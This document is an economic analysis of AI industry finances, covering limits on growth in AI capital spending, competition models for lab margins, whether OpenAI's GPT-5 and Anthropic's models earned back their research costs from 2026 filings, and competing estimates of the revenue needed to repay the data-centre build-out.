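Growth in AI spending has to slow eventually, because the money comes out of the world's income. The IMF's *World Economic Outlook* (2026) put world output at $126.3 trillion in 2026 and projected $158.4 trillion for 2031, an increase of about 4.6% a year before adjusting for inflation. The four largest spenders plan to invest about $730 billion in 2026 (the midpoint of Fitzgerald's range), or about 0.6% of world output. The table shows the years in which their spending would first pass 5% and 10% of world output if both trends continued.

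| Yearly growth in spending | Passes 5% of world output | Passes 10% of world output |
|---|---|---|
| 1.3 times | 2036 | 2040 |
| 1.8 times | 2030 | 2032 |
| 2.5 times | 2029 | 2030 |

The middle row is close to the current pace of 84% a year. The starting point makes little difference. With TrendForce's figure of $957 billion for nine companies, the dates stay the same or move forward by one or two years.

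The 2.5-fold row roughly matches the current growth rate of training compute, according to *Memory Scarcity, Open Models, and the Restructuring of the AI Industry, 2026-2030* (2026), a set of scenarios for the industry. Spending would grow more slowly than compute if computing got cheaper. In the paper's base case, the cost of each operation falls by 25% a year, so 2.5 times as many operations would cost about 1.9 times as much. In its shortage scenario, scarce memory chips limit the fall to 10%, so the same number of operations would cost 2.25 times as much.

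The world invests roughly a quarter of its annual output in everything it builds, including houses, roads and factories. If AI companies spent 5% of world output on computing, they would use about a fifth of that investment. For the spending to pay for itself, customers would eventually have to spend even more than the companies did, either on AI or on services that AI improves.

Patel objected that AI would make the economy itself grow faster. Amodei agreed, and suggested growth of 10–20% a year. But he pointed out that compute was growing threefold a year, and that the economy certainly wouldn't grow that fast. Even if world output grew by 20% a year from 2027, spending that grew 1.8-fold a year would pass 5% of output in 2032 instead of 2030, and 10% in 2034 instead of 2032.

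Growth can slow well before it reaches this ceiling, and Telecompaper reports that TrendForce already expects growth to fall from 106% in 2026 to 60% in 2027. By the formula for company profit, slower growth in training costs helps the labs. Revenue growth would probably slow at about the same time, though, and a lab's profit depends heavily on which slows first. A lab collects a large income from its last expensive model if training budgets level off before customers' spending does, but in the opposite case it has already paid for a model that customers won't buy enough of.

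### What competition does to margins

Even if training budgets stop growing, labs need a gross margin large enough to pay for them. Amodei told Patel that a small number of competing labs would keep such a margin, citing Cournot equilibrium. In the model Antoine Augustin Cournot published in 1838, each firm decides how much to produce, and the price then adjusts until customers buy everything produced. A firm that produces more pushes down the price of everything it sells, so it stops expanding while the price is still above its costs.

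Suppose there are n firms of equal size, and that a 1% fall in price raises total use by e%, which economists call the elasticity of demand. If one firm produces 1% more, total output rises by 1/n%, and the price falls by 1/(n × e)%. The firm stops expanding when the revenue it loses through the lower price equals its profit on the extra sales, which happens when:

> gross margin = 1/(n × e)

The gross margin is also the largest training share a lab can afford, so the formula shows how much training labs can pay for in each kind of market.

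| Number of equal firms | e = 0.75 | e = 1 | e = 1.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 67% | 50% | 33% |
| 3 | 44% | 33% | 22% |
| 4 | 33% | 25% | 17% |
| 10 | 13% | 10% | 7% |

Amodei was right that margins don't fall to zero with three or four firms, but they may be too small to pay for the training in his example. With three firms and an elasticity of 1, labs can afford to spend only a third of their compute budget on training, not the half he assumes. To get his 67% margin, three firms would need an elasticity of 0.5, meaning that halving the price would raise use by only about 40%.

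That is hard to reconcile with what the industry says about its customers. In a 2025 blog post that Hao and Merrill quote, Altman wrote that lower prices "lead to much more use". If use rises by a larger percentage than prices fall, e is above 1 and the most three labs can spend on training is less than a third of their compute budgets. Cournot's firms all sell the same product, but Amodei thinks AI models differ from one another more than cloud services do, with each better at different kinds of programming, for example. A lab whose customers prefer its model can charge more than the formula implies.

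Labs do much worse if they sell identical products and compete on price, even if there are only two of them. The French mathematician Joseph Bertrand made this criticism of Cournot in 1883. If two labs can each serve a customer for $1 and both charge $3, either can take the whole market by charging $2.90. The other then charges $2.80, and so on until both charge $1. The gross margin is then zero, so neither lab can afford any training.

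Which theory fits better depends largely on whether the labs have spare capacity. A lab whose data centres are full gains nothing by undercutting a rival, because it couldn't serve the customers it won. The economists David Kreps and José Scheinkman showed in 1983 that when firms first build capacity and then compete on price, the result can be the same as Cournot's. AI labs do order their compute long before they set prices, so Cournot's theory is a reasonable guide while compute is scarce, but would be a poor one in a glut. Healthy margins in 2026, when labs were short of capacity, are therefore weak evidence of what margins would be if they had too much.

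So far, labs have competed mainly by releasing better models. Zhang and colleagues found that developers of closed models, which customers can use only through the developer or its partners, changed a version's list price in fewer than 5% of months. The price of a given level of quality still fell by about 70% a year, because new models offered more for the money. Competing this way protects the margin on each sale, but labs pay for it through their training budgets.

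The economist John Sutton explained in *Sunk Costs and Market Structure* (1991) why an industry like this may have only a few firms no matter how large its market becomes. When the cost of entering a market is fixed, a larger market has room for more firms. But when companies can attract customers by spending more on research or advertising, a larger market gives them a reason to spend more, which raises the cost of competing.

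Suppose customers spend $900 billion a year on AI whatever the price, meaning demand has an elasticity of 1. Under Cournot's formula, three labs would each have $300 billion of revenue and keep a third of it, $100 billion, as gross profit. If each spends $80 billion on training, each makes $20 billion. A fourth lab would cut each lab's gross profit to $56 billion, too little to cover training, so it would do better to stay out.

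If the market grew to $3.6 trillion and training still cost $80 billion, there would be room for six labs. If the existing labs raised their training budgets to $320 billion each, there would again be room for only three. Amodei made a similar point when he told Patel that a new entrant would need something like $100 billion and rare skills, and that its arrival would push profits down. *Power Couple?* (2026) models AI and renewable energy, with two AI developers that choose how capable to make their systems and then set prices. In that model, a market that is too small can support only one of them.

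This supplies the condition missing from Amodei's argument. If competition pushes the training share above the gross margin, labs lose money until one of them closes, merges or stops competing. With an elasticity of 1, going from three labs to two raises the gross margin from 33% to 50%, which may be enough for the remaining two to stop losing money. But the survivors aren't guaranteed a profit. If training cost each lab $100 billion in the $900 billion market, all three would just break even. Losses can also continue for years before a lab exits, because a parent company such as Google can cover them.

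### Do margins need a permanent lead?

Patel doubted that the industry could reach a steady state. He argued that the quality of the alternatives limits a lab's margin, so labs make money only while they keep improving. He guessed that a lab that stopped training would stay profitable for about two months. That looks reasonable for customers who can switch easily, since models lose share quickly on OpenRouter. Sevilla and colleagues similarly note that Google's Gemini 3 Pro had arguably overtaken GPT-5 within three months.

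Spending can be steady while the technology keeps changing, even though Patel was right that labs can't treat training as an investment phase that will end. A lab that spends $50 billion on training every year, gets a better model each time and covers the cost from revenue is in equilibrium, even if each model soon becomes obsolete. The lab doesn't always have to be ahead, as long as it stays close enough that some customers prefer it. Some of its spending also produces know-how that it can use in later models. Zhang and colleagues estimate that this know-how loses 40–50% of its value in a year, compared with 96% for the model itself.

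If progress stopped, models would become more alike and margins would shrink, but labs would also have much less reason to train. A lab that spends half its compute budget on training needs $2 of revenue from each dollar of inference to break even, while one that spends a tenth needs only $1.11. The labs would be in more danger if progress slowed without stopping. Their models might no longer be good enough to hold off cheaper rivals, while each lab still felt it had to spend half its budget trying to get ahead.

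### Can free models take the market?

The cheaper rivals would probably be open-weight models, which anyone with suitable hardware can download and run. *AI Models as Standalone P&Ls* raises competition from these models as the main gap in Amodei's account. If a lab spends $10 billion on a model and a free one matches it six months later, the lab may not have time to earn its money back. Many companies can host the same free model, so the price of using it should fall close to the cost of running it, as Bertrand predicted.

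*Memory Scarcity, Open Models, and the Restructuring of the AI Industry, 2026-2030* describes a future in which open models take over routine programming, drafting and search, while the leading labs survive by selling to a minority of customers with very difficult or heavily regulated work. The labs' margins could stay high, but they would have far fewer sales to cover the cost of training.

If the lab in Amodei's example lost two-thirds of its $150 billion of revenue but still earned $3 for each dollar it spent on inference, its gross profit would fall from $100 billion to about $33 billion. That would not cover its $50 billion of training, although its gross margin would still be 67%. The lab would have to raise its prices, cut its training budget or lose money.

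The evidence on how far customers treat models as interchangeable is mixed. On OpenRouter, which offers many open models, the ten best-selling versions took 88% of paid revenue in a typical week, so customers do have strong preferences. But they care about having the newest model much more for some tasks than for others. A leading version lost half its share of programming work in nine weeks and half its share of role-playing in seven months, while its share of translation didn't decline at all. For tasks where customers are satisfied with an old model, a free one may soon be good enough. Programming made up about half of the traffic that OpenRouter classified, which helps the labs as long as programmers keep wanting better models.

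### Does a race to win burn up the profit?

Some people expect one lab to win everything, perhaps by being first to build AI that can improve itself. *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (2026) traces models of such a contest back to work on patent races around 1980, in which companies compete to make an invention that only one of them can own. If the prize is large enough, they might spend its full value trying to win it.

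How much they spend depends on how spending affects the chance of winning. If the biggest spender is certain to win, equal rivals will together spend the whole value of the prize on average. In a less extreme version, made famous by the economist Gordon Tullock, a firm's chance of winning equals its share of total spending. Three equal labs competing for a $900 billion prize would then spend $200 billion each, or two-thirds of the prize in total. Each would make $100 billion on average, but the winner would make $700 billion and the other two would lose $200 billion each.

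AI companies compete in rounds, one for each new model, and this also tends to preserve some of the profit. *On Rent Dissipation in Dynamic Multi-battle Contests* (2026) proves that two equally matched rivals never spend the full value of the prize if a finite number of rounds can decide the contest. A common reason is that whoever falls behind has less to gain from spending heavily. The proof covers only two rivals and assumes they know what the prize is worth.

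The race may also benefit everyone except the companies in it. Zhang and colleagues calculate that when a lab releases a better model, rivals lose only about 75 cents of business for each dollar of benefit that customers get beyond what they pay. They conclude that society would gain from more investment in new models. But that benefit goes to customers, so labs can't use it to pay their suppliers.

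Overestimating the prize could do more harm than the race itself. If the three labs in Tullock's contest believe the prize is worth $1.8 trillion when it is really worth $900 billion, they will spend $400 billion each, or $1.2 trillion in total. The winner still makes a $500 billion profit, but the two losers lose $800 billion between them, part of which their lenders may have to bear.

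## Do AI labs earn enough to cover their computing?

In the first nine months of 2026, Anthropic's revenue was about 1.8 times its entire computing bill, including research. OpenAI's revenue in 2025 was about three-quarters of its bill. The difference is partly because sales of AI grew enormously between the two periods, and partly because OpenAI also has to run its models for the hundreds of millions of people who use ChatGPT without paying.

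### Did GPT-5 pay for itself?

Sevilla and colleagues estimated that GPT-5 earned back only about 40% of its research costs. OpenAI doesn't publish accounts for each model, so they pieced together GPT-5's finances from company-wide figures in press reports and OpenAI's statements. OpenAI's monthly revenue first passed $1 billion in July 2025 and reached about $1.7 billion by the end of the year. If it grew steadily in between, OpenAI took in about $6 billion in the four months before GPT-5.2 replaced GPT-5 in December.

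The cost of inference is harder to estimate. Press reports put OpenAI's 2025 revenue at $13.1 billion and its gross margin at 33%, which implies that it spent about $8.8 billion on running its models. Sevilla and colleagues assumed that this cost rose in proportion to revenue and added a little for networking and other equipment, which put GPT-5's share at slightly over $4 billion. The resulting gross margin is about 30%, with a 90% range of 25% to 45%. They published the study in January 2026 and raised their estimate of inference costs in March because of new information.

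| GPT-5's four months | Estimate |
|---|---|
| Revenue | $6bn |
| Inference compute | $4bn |
| Staff, excluding research | $1bn |
| Sales and marketing | $0.5bn |
| Legal, offices and administration | $0.2bn |

After these costs, OpenAI roughly broke even before paying for any research. Including the roughly 20% of revenue it reportedly owed Microsoft, it probably made a loss. The staff figure may also be too low. Sevilla and colleagues assigned 40% of staff pay to running the models, to match the share of compute that went to inference. But in their revised figures for 2025, $8.8 billion for inference and $8.3 billion for research compute, that share was about half. Using half would add roughly $0.3 billion to costs.

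The $5 billion of research costs set against GPT-5's gross profit covers only the period from April 2025, when OpenAI released its previous reasoning model, o3, to GPT-5's launch in August. It is part of the roughly $15 billion that OpenAI spent on research and development in 2025, including staff and data.

The starting date is arbitrary, so the analysis also covers a longer period that includes GPT-5.2. By early March 2026, the combined models had earned about $4 billion in gross profit, against research costs of more than $7 billion. At the latest rate of $700 million a month, OpenAI would have needed at least four more months to cover the difference.

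Equilibrium requires the share of compute spending that goes to training to be below the gross margin. OpenAI did not meet this condition in 2025, when it spent about 49% of its compute budget on research and had a gross margin of 33%. Its revenue fell about $4 billion short of its compute bill alone.

Free users account for much of that. Serving them took almost half of OpenAI's inference compute, and serving paying customers cost only about $4.5 billion. The gross margin on paying customers alone was about 66%. OpenAI could reasonably treat the cost of serving free users as marketing, though it still has to pay for the chips. It could also try to earn money from free users with advertisements, which Sevilla and colleagues thought might bring in $2–15 billion a year.

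These are estimates for one lab in 2025. OpenAI expected its revenue to nearly triple in 2026, so its margins may have changed a lot since.

### Anthropic's accounts for 2026

The figures for Anthropic are much firmer, because the company had to publish accounts before selling shares to the public. It filed a prospectus on October 26, 2026, and an amendment on November 2 that added unaudited third-quarter results. The table combines figures from Sacra's profile *Anthropic* with the first-half totals in EconoTimes' *Anthropic Filing Shows $8.945 Billion in Compute and Infrastructure Expense* (2026). The first-quarter figures are those totals minus the second-quarter figures.

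| 2026 | First quarter | Second quarter | Third quarter |
|---|---|---|---|
| Revenue | $4.7bn | $11.6bn | $17.0bn |
| Compute and infrastructure | $3.4bn | $5.6bn | $9.9bn |
| Revenue per compute dollar | $1.40 | $2.08 | $1.72 |
| Operating result | −$1.7bn | $1.0bn | −$0.6bn |

The operating loss in the third quarter includes $2.0 billion of non-cash charges for a programme that matches employees' donations. Without such charges and share-based pay, Anthropic's operating margin was 15%, down from 19% in the second quarter, according to Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic's growth slowed and costs jumped in the third quarter*. Press reports in October had put the third-quarter figure at 11%.

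Anthropic also reported a net loss of $104 billion for the nine months, mostly because its shares rose in value. It had borrowed money through convertible notes, which are loans that can turn into shares. When the shares became more valuable, so did the notes, and accounting rules count that increase as a loss. Sacra attributes $94 billion of the net loss to changes of this kind, which took no cash out of the company.

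Anthropic's operations generated $6.6 billion in cash in the nine months, after using $2 billion in the same period a year earlier. At the end of September it had $132 billion in cash and short-term investments and could borrow another $15 billion.

### How much of the computing serves customers?

Accounts of how Anthropic divides its compute seem to contradict each other. Kahn reports that in the first half of 2026 Anthropic spent $2.4 billion on serving customers and $9.7 billion on computing and infrastructure for research. Those add up to $12.1 billion, but Anthropic's total for compute and infrastructure was $8.9 billion.

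The most likely explanation is that the $9.7 billion covers all research and development, including salaries, which would make the other figures consistent. Gan reports that at least 73% of the compute went to uses other than paying customers, so at most 27%, or $2.4 billion, went to serving those customers. *Anthropic's IPO filing shows most of its compute goes to R&D* (Downing, 2026) likewise puts the customers' share at less than a third. The remaining $6.5 billion paid for research, free users and Anthropic's own use of its models. That leaves at least $3.2 billion of the research budget for staff and other costs.

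Anthropic had $16.3 billion of revenue and spent $2.4 billion on compute for paying customers, so its gross margin was about 85%, the same figure as in Palazzolo's *Why Anthropic's 85% Margin Is a Reality Check for Skeptics*. The training share is less certain, but it can't be above 73%, and Downing's account of the filing implies that it was more than half. If it was only half, and the rest of the compute served paying or free users, the gross margin including free users would be about 73%. In either case Anthropic's training share was well below its margin, so it met the equilibrium condition.

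Anthropic's revenue in the first half of 2026 was about 14 times as high as in the first half of 2025, while Kahn reports that the cost of serving customers rose by only 135%. These figures imply that its gross margin rose from little more than 10% to 85% in a year. A margin that changes so quickly may not be stable, and Anthropic earned the 85% while it was short of compute and had little reason to cut prices.

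Anthropic's revenue would also be slightly lower under a stricter measure. Cape Fear Advisors (2026), in *Anthropic, First Read*, pointed out that the company counts sales through cloud marketplaces at their gross value, so when a business buys Claude through a service such as Amazon's Bedrock, Anthropic's revenue includes the cloud company's share. If those fees were, hypothetically, a tenth of revenue, second-quarter revenue per dollar of compute would be $1.87 instead of $2.08.

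Even so, Anthropic's models seem to have earned back their research costs, which GPT-5 didn't. A test like the one Sevilla and colleagues used compares gross profit in the first half of 2026 with research costs in the second half of 2025. Anthropic's compute bill in the second half of 2025 was at most about $5.4 billion, assuming it didn't fall between the fourth quarter and the first quarter of 2026. If all of that went to research, and other research costs were already at their 2026 level of at most $5.2 billion, the total would be $10.6 billion. Gross profit was at least $11.8 billion, even after deducting compute for free users. On these pessimistic assumptions, the models earned about $1.10 for each dollar of research, compared with $0.40 for GPT-5.

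### Why each compute dollar earned less in the third quarter

Revenue per dollar spent on compute fell from $2.08 to $1.72, mainly because Anthropic rented extra capacity at short notice. Short-term contracts accounted for $5.0 billion of the $9.9 billion it spent on compute in the third quarter. *Anthropic swings to $567m Q3 operating loss on $5bn of short-term compute* (Rijo, 2026) quotes the company as saying that such compute "currently costs significantly more" than capacity under its multi-year contracts.

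Price cuts had a smaller effect. Nolan reports that lower prices for new models and contractual discounts reduced revenue by about $600 million between the two quarters. Without these cuts and discounts, the third-quarter figure would have been about $1.78, so they explain roughly a sixth of the fall.

Anthropic didn't publish the extra cost of short-term compute. At the second quarter's ratio, and without the price cuts, it would have spent about $1.4 billion less on compute. For short-term capacity to explain that difference, it would have to cost about 40% more than the same capacity under a long contract, or even more if Anthropic was already renting some at short notice in the second quarter. A premium of that size is plausible during a shortage, but extra research could also explain part of the fall.

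Revenue still grew more than compute spending between the second and third quarters, by $5.4 billion compared with $4.3 billion, or $1.25 for each additional dollar spent on compute. Between the first and second quarters, it had grown by more than $3 for each additional dollar. Some of the new compute went to research that will earn money only later, so the drop overstates how much less profitable expansion had become. But a lab that looked only at its average revenue of $1.72 per dollar of compute would overestimate what its next dollar was likely to earn.

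Anthropic plans to replace the short-term capacity with cheaper long-term capacity, much of it in a system of dedicated data centres called Anthropic Direct. If that removed the whole premium, its adjusted margin in a quarter like the third would be about 23% instead of 15%. But it would have to keep paying for the capacity for many years.

### Long contracts and customers who can leave

Anthropic has committed to spend far more on computing than its customers have committed to pay it. Kahn found at least $475 billion of commitments for cloud computing in the October prospectus, and up to $750 billion including leases of chips. At the end of June, Anthropic's contract backlog, the revenue that customers have contracted to pay but that it hasn't yet earned, was $10.8 billion, or a little over two cents for every dollar of cloud computing it had promised to buy.

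By the time of the amendment, commitments had risen to $895 billion and the backlog to $13.8 billion. The $895 billion excludes a further $150–175 billion of estimated payments for compute, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Discloses $895.4 Billion in Commitments, $16.96 Billion Q3 Revenue* (2026). The backlog grew more slowly than sales, so it fell from 93% of a quarter's revenue in June to 81% in September.

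The comparison makes Anthropic's position look worse than it is. About 79% of revenue in the first nine months came from customers who paid for what they used, and most of that revenue never enters the backlog. The commitments also run for up to two decades. MarketWatch's *Behind Anthropic's 1,127% revenue surge* (2026) reports that $69.8 billion is due by the end of September 2027 and $447.5 billion by the end of 2030. The rest is due by 2045.

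Fixed costs turn a modest fall in sales into a large fall in profit. In the third quarter, a 15% drop in revenue would have eliminated Anthropic's adjusted profit of about $2.5 billion if its costs had stayed the same. If it could also have cut its compute bill by 15%, it would have kept about $1.5 billion of that profit.

A simple projection shows how long Anthropic could survive if growth stopped. Sacra estimates that its revenue was running at $80 billion a year at the end of October. At the third quarter's rate, its costs other than compute, excluding share-based pay and donations, were about $18 billion a year. If revenue and these other costs stayed the same, and Anthropic paid for the compute it has already promised to buy but ordered no more, its compute payments would average $116 billion a year from October 2027 to the end of 2030.

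| Revenue per year | Cash gained or lost, year to September 2027 | Cash gained or lost per year after that | Savings of $132bn run out |
|---|---|---|---|
| $40bn | −$48bn | −$94bn | August 2028 |
| $80bn | −$8bn | −$54bn | early 2030 |
| $134bn | $46bn | $0 | not before 2031 |

The table leaves out whatever Anthropic raises by selling shares to the public and its ability to end some contracts early, such as the one with SpaceX. Both would help its money last longer. The table also leaves out the extra $150–175 billion of payments, which would make the money run out sooner.

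So Anthropic could survive several years without growth, but it would have to raise its revenue by about two-thirds to pay its bills through 2030. It would need about $200 billion a year to keep earning $1.72 for every dollar it spends on computing. Williams similarly concluded that Anthropic's revenue has to reach hundreds of billions of dollars a year to recoup its commitments.

Keeping customers therefore matters more than the size of the backlog. So far they have mostly spent more. Anthropic's net revenue retention was about 900%, meaning existing customers were spending roughly nine times as much as a year earlier. But the five largest customers brought in about a quarter of revenue in the first nine months, and a large buyer can switch suppliers quickly. Sacra gives the example of Spellbook, which uses AI to review contracts and moved much of its model spending to OpenAI after Anthropic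 launched a competing legal product.

Anthropic has been offering large customers lower prices if they sign multi-year contracts with a minimum payment. These contracts make revenue safer but reduce the margin on each sale. They can't remove the mismatch, because few customers would agree to pay for AI until 2045 when they don't know which lab will have the best model next year.

### OpenAI's larger plan

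OpenAI expects to lose cash for the rest of the decade. *OpenAI said $600bn for compute. July's deck says $856bn* (Stan, 2026) describes a presentation, reported by the *Financial Times*, that OpenAI prepared in July 2026 for a computing deal. In it, OpenAI forecast total negative free cash flow of $278 billion from 2026 to 2030, even with annual revenue rising from about $36 billion to $350 billion over that period.

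In February, OpenAI told investors that it aimed to spend around $600 billion on compute by 2030. Its July presentation put the figure at about $856 billion, or 43% more, though some of the increase may only reflect the inclusion of infrastructure. Over roughly the same months, its forecast cash loss fell from $305 billion to $278 billion. Stan explains that partners are financing much of the construction, and the partners' spending doesn't appear in OpenAI's free cash flow. OpenAI will presumably still have to pay them back through rent or fees.

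If OpenAI's revenue grows steadily between the two forecasts, by about 77% a year, it will total $760 billion over the five years. That is $0.89 for each dollar of planned compute, up from about $0.77 in 2025 but only around half of what Anthropic earned per dollar of compute in the third quarter of 2026. The comparison is a little unfair to OpenAI, because some of the infrastructure it pays for by 2030 will earn money afterwards.

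The plan also depends heavily on revenue in its last few years. If revenue reached only $175 billion in 2030, still almost five times the 2026 figure, total revenue over the five years would be about $300 billion lower. With spending unchanged, the cash loss would more than double to about $575 billion.

Anthropic's $895 billion is a total of purchase commitments and leases, but OpenAI's $856 billion is a plan, and OpenAI can still cut any part it hasn't yet contracted for. The plan is therefore a better guide to how much outside money OpenAI would like to use than to how much it would owe if sales disappointed.

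### Could a lab stop training and live on its existing models?

Some defenders of the labs argue that customers already pay more for a model than it costs to run, so a lab that ran out of investors could stop training and collect the profit. Anthropic's 85% gross margin supports this argument. A common but much weaker piece of evidence is that independent companies host open-weight models for much less than the leading labs charge, presumably without losing money. The leading models may be larger and cost more to run.

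For OpenAI in late 2025, the argument fails even if we accept its premises. Excluding research costs, OpenAI's operations roughly broke even, and they probably lost money after Microsoft took its share. To make a profit, OpenAI would have had to restrict free use as well as stop research. Restricting free use might have saved about $2 billion over GPT-5's four months, but it would have driven away many future subscribers.

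Anthropic looks like a much better candidate. Without its $9.7 billion of research costs, its operating loss of $0.7 billion in the first half of 2026 would have been a profit of $9.0 billion. But most of the research money went on chips and data centres, and much of that cost would remain if researchers stopped using them. Immediately after stopping research, Anthropic could count on saving only staff and other costs of at least $3.2 billion, which would leave a profit of about $2.5 billion.

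The problem grows as the larger contracts begin. If the first-half split still held in the third quarter, paying customers used compute worth about $11 billion a year. Anthropic has to pay $69.8 billion in the year to September 2027. If it stopped doing research, it would need to rent out most of the compute its customers didn't use.

A single lab that stopped might manage this because its rivals would want the chips, but those rivals would also take its customers. On OpenRouter, the typical leading model lost half its market share within twelve weeks. Businesses with long contracts and staff trained on one product would switch more slowly, but a lab with an ageing model would probably have to cut its prices to keep them.

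If every lab stopped training new models at once, customers would have no better model to switch to, and the existing models could stay profitable to run for years. But the labs would all be trying to rent out their research chips at the same time, with few buyers. Rents would collapse, and if the labs used the spare chips to compete for customers, the prices customers pay would collapse too. Each lab would also have a strong reason to start training again before the others did. Google could keep training throughout, since its advertising business can pay for the research.

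The argument therefore gives good reason to think that AI services would survive a financial crisis, because someone could buy a bankrupt lab's models and run them at a profit without taking on its old contracts. But there is little reason in it to expect that the lab itself would survive, or that the companies that built data centres for it would get their money back.

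## How much revenue would repay the build-out?

To repay what Amazon, Microsoft, Alphabet and Meta plan to spend in 2026 alone, their data centres would have to bring in about $300 billion a year if the chips last five years, or about $400 billion a year if they last only three. Published estimates for the whole build-out range from $650 billion to $6 trillion a year, largely because they measure different things.

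### What one year's spending has to earn

A data centre's revenue has to pay for the assets as they wear out, give investors a return and cover running costs such as electricity, repairs and staff:

> revenue needed per year = value of the assets × (1/useful life + required return) ÷ share of revenue left after running costs

Suppose a server costs $1 million and lasts five years. It loses $200,000 of value a year, and investors who want a 10% return expect another $100,000. If running costs take 40% of revenue, the other 60% must cover this $300,000, so customers must pay $500,000 a year.

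The next table shows the same calculation for $730 billion, the midpoint of the four companies' spending plans for 2026. The calculation assumes that all four split their spending as Alphabet does, 65% on equipment and 35% on buildings, and that the buildings last twenty years.

| Yearly cost | Equipment lasts five years | Equipment lasts three years |
|---|---|---|
| Wear on $475bn of equipment | $95bn | $158bn |
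| Wear on $256bn of buildings | $13bn | $13bn |
| 10% return on all of it | $73bn | $73bn |
| Total | $181bn | $244bn |
| Revenue needed, with running costs at 40% | $301bn | $407bn |

The revenue needed depends more on how long the equipment lasts than on the exact return. Raising the return from 10% to 12% adds $24 billion a year, while cutting the equipment's life from five years to three adds $105 billion a year.

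The formula slightly overstates the revenue needed, because it requires a return on the full purchase price every year, even after the owner has recovered part of it. If the owner recovered the money in equal yearly payments, as on a mortgage, the two answers would be about $260 billion and $370 billion. But the formula also assumes that a chip earns as much in its last year as in its first. If the equipment's revenue fell by 20% a year over five years, the mortgage method would require about $350 billion in the first year.

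By the original formula, each dollar of spending requires about 41 cents of revenue a year, and each year's spending adds to the total. The four companies spent about $250 billion in 2024 and $359 billion in 2025. If they spend $730 billion in 2026 and $1 trillion in 2027, the four years of spending will require about $965 billion of revenue a year. AI revenue doesn't have to cover all of that, since some of the spending is on other things.

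### Why the published estimates are so far apart

David Cahn, a partner at the venture capital firm Sequoia Capital, made this kind of calculation famous. In *AI's $200B Question*, published in September 2023, he started with the roughly $50 billion a year that Nvidia expected from AI chips. He doubled it to cover electricity, buildings and the other costs of a data centre, then doubled it again because the companies using the chips would need a gross margin of about 50%. The result was $200 billion in revenue needed to repay the spending. By June 2024 Nvidia's expected sales had tripled, so the same method gave $600 billion.

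Cahn's method gives the revenue that the chips bought in one year must earn over their lifetime. Dubach describes this as a yearly requirement, which is correct only if companies buy the same amount of chips every year. Cahn's method also leaves out any profit for the cloud companies that own the chips.

In 2025 Cahn called his question "quaint" in *AI CapEx Now Hinges on Deus ex machina*. He argued that only artificial general intelligence (AI that can do nearly all the intellectual work people do) could justify the spending that companies were then proposing. Anthropic's revenue was running at a little over $5 billion a year at the time. Sacra estimates that it had reached about $80 billion a year by October 2026. Revenue from ordinary business use has therefore grown much faster than he allowed for, but spending plans have also grown a lot.

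JPMorgan's estimate is the lowest, at $650 billion of revenue a year for a 10% return, equivalent to $35 a month from every iPhone user. J.P. Morgan Asset Management repeated it in January 2026. The bank's original report, quoted in 3DTested's *J.P. Morgan calls out AI spend*, applied the figure to all the investment it expected through 2030, about $5 trillion, and said the revenue would have to continue "into perpetuity". Fortune (2026) reports that JPMorgan raised its investment estimate to $5.5 trillion in June 2026.

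A 10% return on $5 trillion is $500 billion a year. If 65% of the money is spent on equipment that lasts five years, replacing it would cost another $650 billion a year, and electricity would add to that. So a revenue figure of $650 billion is far too low if it means total revenue. It makes more sense as the amount left after running costs and most of the cost of replacing chips.

Bain & Company, a consulting firm, based its estimate on the ratio of capital expenditure to revenue instead of a return on investment. Bain's *How Can We Meet AI's Insatiable Demand for Compute Power?* (2025) estimated that the world would need to invest about $500 billion a year in data centres by 2030. Cloud companies can sustain capital expenditure of about a quarter of their revenue, so Bain calculated that this investment would require $2 trillion in annual revenue. Even if companies moved all their on-premises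 computing to the cloud and reinvested the money AI saved them on sales, marketing, customer support and research, revenue would still be $800 billion short.

A year later Bain applied the same ratio to a much bigger budget. *AI needs $6tn a year by 2031* (Dina, 2026) reports that Bain now expects spending of up to $1.5 trillion a year, which would require $6 trillion of annual revenue. Bain thinks existing AI products could supply $1.2–1.8 trillion of this. Advertising in chatbots, self-driving vehicles, robots and industrial simulations might add about $1.5 trillion more, leaving at least $2.7 trillion to come from products that nobody sells yet. Bain's article, *New Innovation Is Required to Fund AI’s $6 Trillion Buildout* (Quinn, 2026), therefore argues that raising productivity won't be enough.

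Bain's ratio of four dollars of revenue to one of capital spending is reasonable for a mature industry. If companies spent the same amount every year for twenty years, so that they had a full stock of buildings to pay for as well as chips, the formula would require about $3.40 of revenue for each dollar of yearly spending. But most AI data centres will still be fairly new in 2031, and even five full years of spending $1.5 trillion a year would require only about $3.1 trillion of yearly revenue. Companies can also spend more than Bain's ratio allows for a while. Meta's capital expenditure in the third quarter of 2026 was 54% of its revenue, and its free cash flow was only slightly negative.

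### Is the build-out $4.9 trillion short?

The research firm Gartner (2026) calculated in October that owners of AI data centres would need a total of $8.5 trillion in revenue through 2030 to cover their announced capital spending, their financing costs and a 12% return. It forecasts that they will receive at most $3.6 trillion of AI revenue in that time, leaving a gap of at least $4.9 trillion.

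Part of this gap is due to timing. Hong (2026), in *The AI boom is nearly $5 trillion short of paying for itself*, reports that Gartner expects spending of $7.5 trillion from 2025 to 2030, including nearly $2 trillion in 2030. A data centre that opens late in 2030 can't earn back its cost by the end of that year.

The formula gives a rough idea of how much this matters. Suppose yearly spending rises from $0.5 trillion in 2025 to $1 trillion in 2026 and $1.8 trillion in 2030, and each dollar starts earning a year after a company spends it. At Gartner's 12% return, owners would need about $6.5 trillion by the end of 2030. That is $2 trillion less than Gartner's figure, but $2.9 trillion more than Gartner expects them to receive.

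| Estimate | Spending it covers | Revenue it requires | Revenue the formula requires |
|---|---|---|---|
| JPMorgan, 2025 | About $5tn through 2030 | $650bn a year | $2.1tn a year |
| Bain, 2025 | $500bn a year | $2tn a year | $1.0tn a year after five years |
| Bain, 2026 | $1.5tn a year | $6tn a year | $3.1tn a year after five years |
| Gartner, 2026 | $7.5tn from 2025 to 2030 | $8.5tn in total by 2030 | $6.5tn in total by 2030 |

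The rest of the gap depends heavily on the share of customers' AI spending that reaches data-centre owners. Hong reports that Gartner puts this share at no more than 30%, and that the rest goes to companies selling applications, models and other services. Since $3.6 trillion is 30% of $12 trillion, Gartner must expect customers to spend about $12 trillion over the period. If half of that reached the owners, they would receive $6 trillion, almost as much as the formula requires.

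Gartner's 30% limit may be too low, since Anthropic spent 58% of its revenue on compute in the third quarter of 2026. But many people use Anthropic's models through another company's software, and that company keeps part of the price. The share of customers' spending that goes to compute is therefore probably between 30% and 58%, and it could rise if competition reduces software companies' margins.

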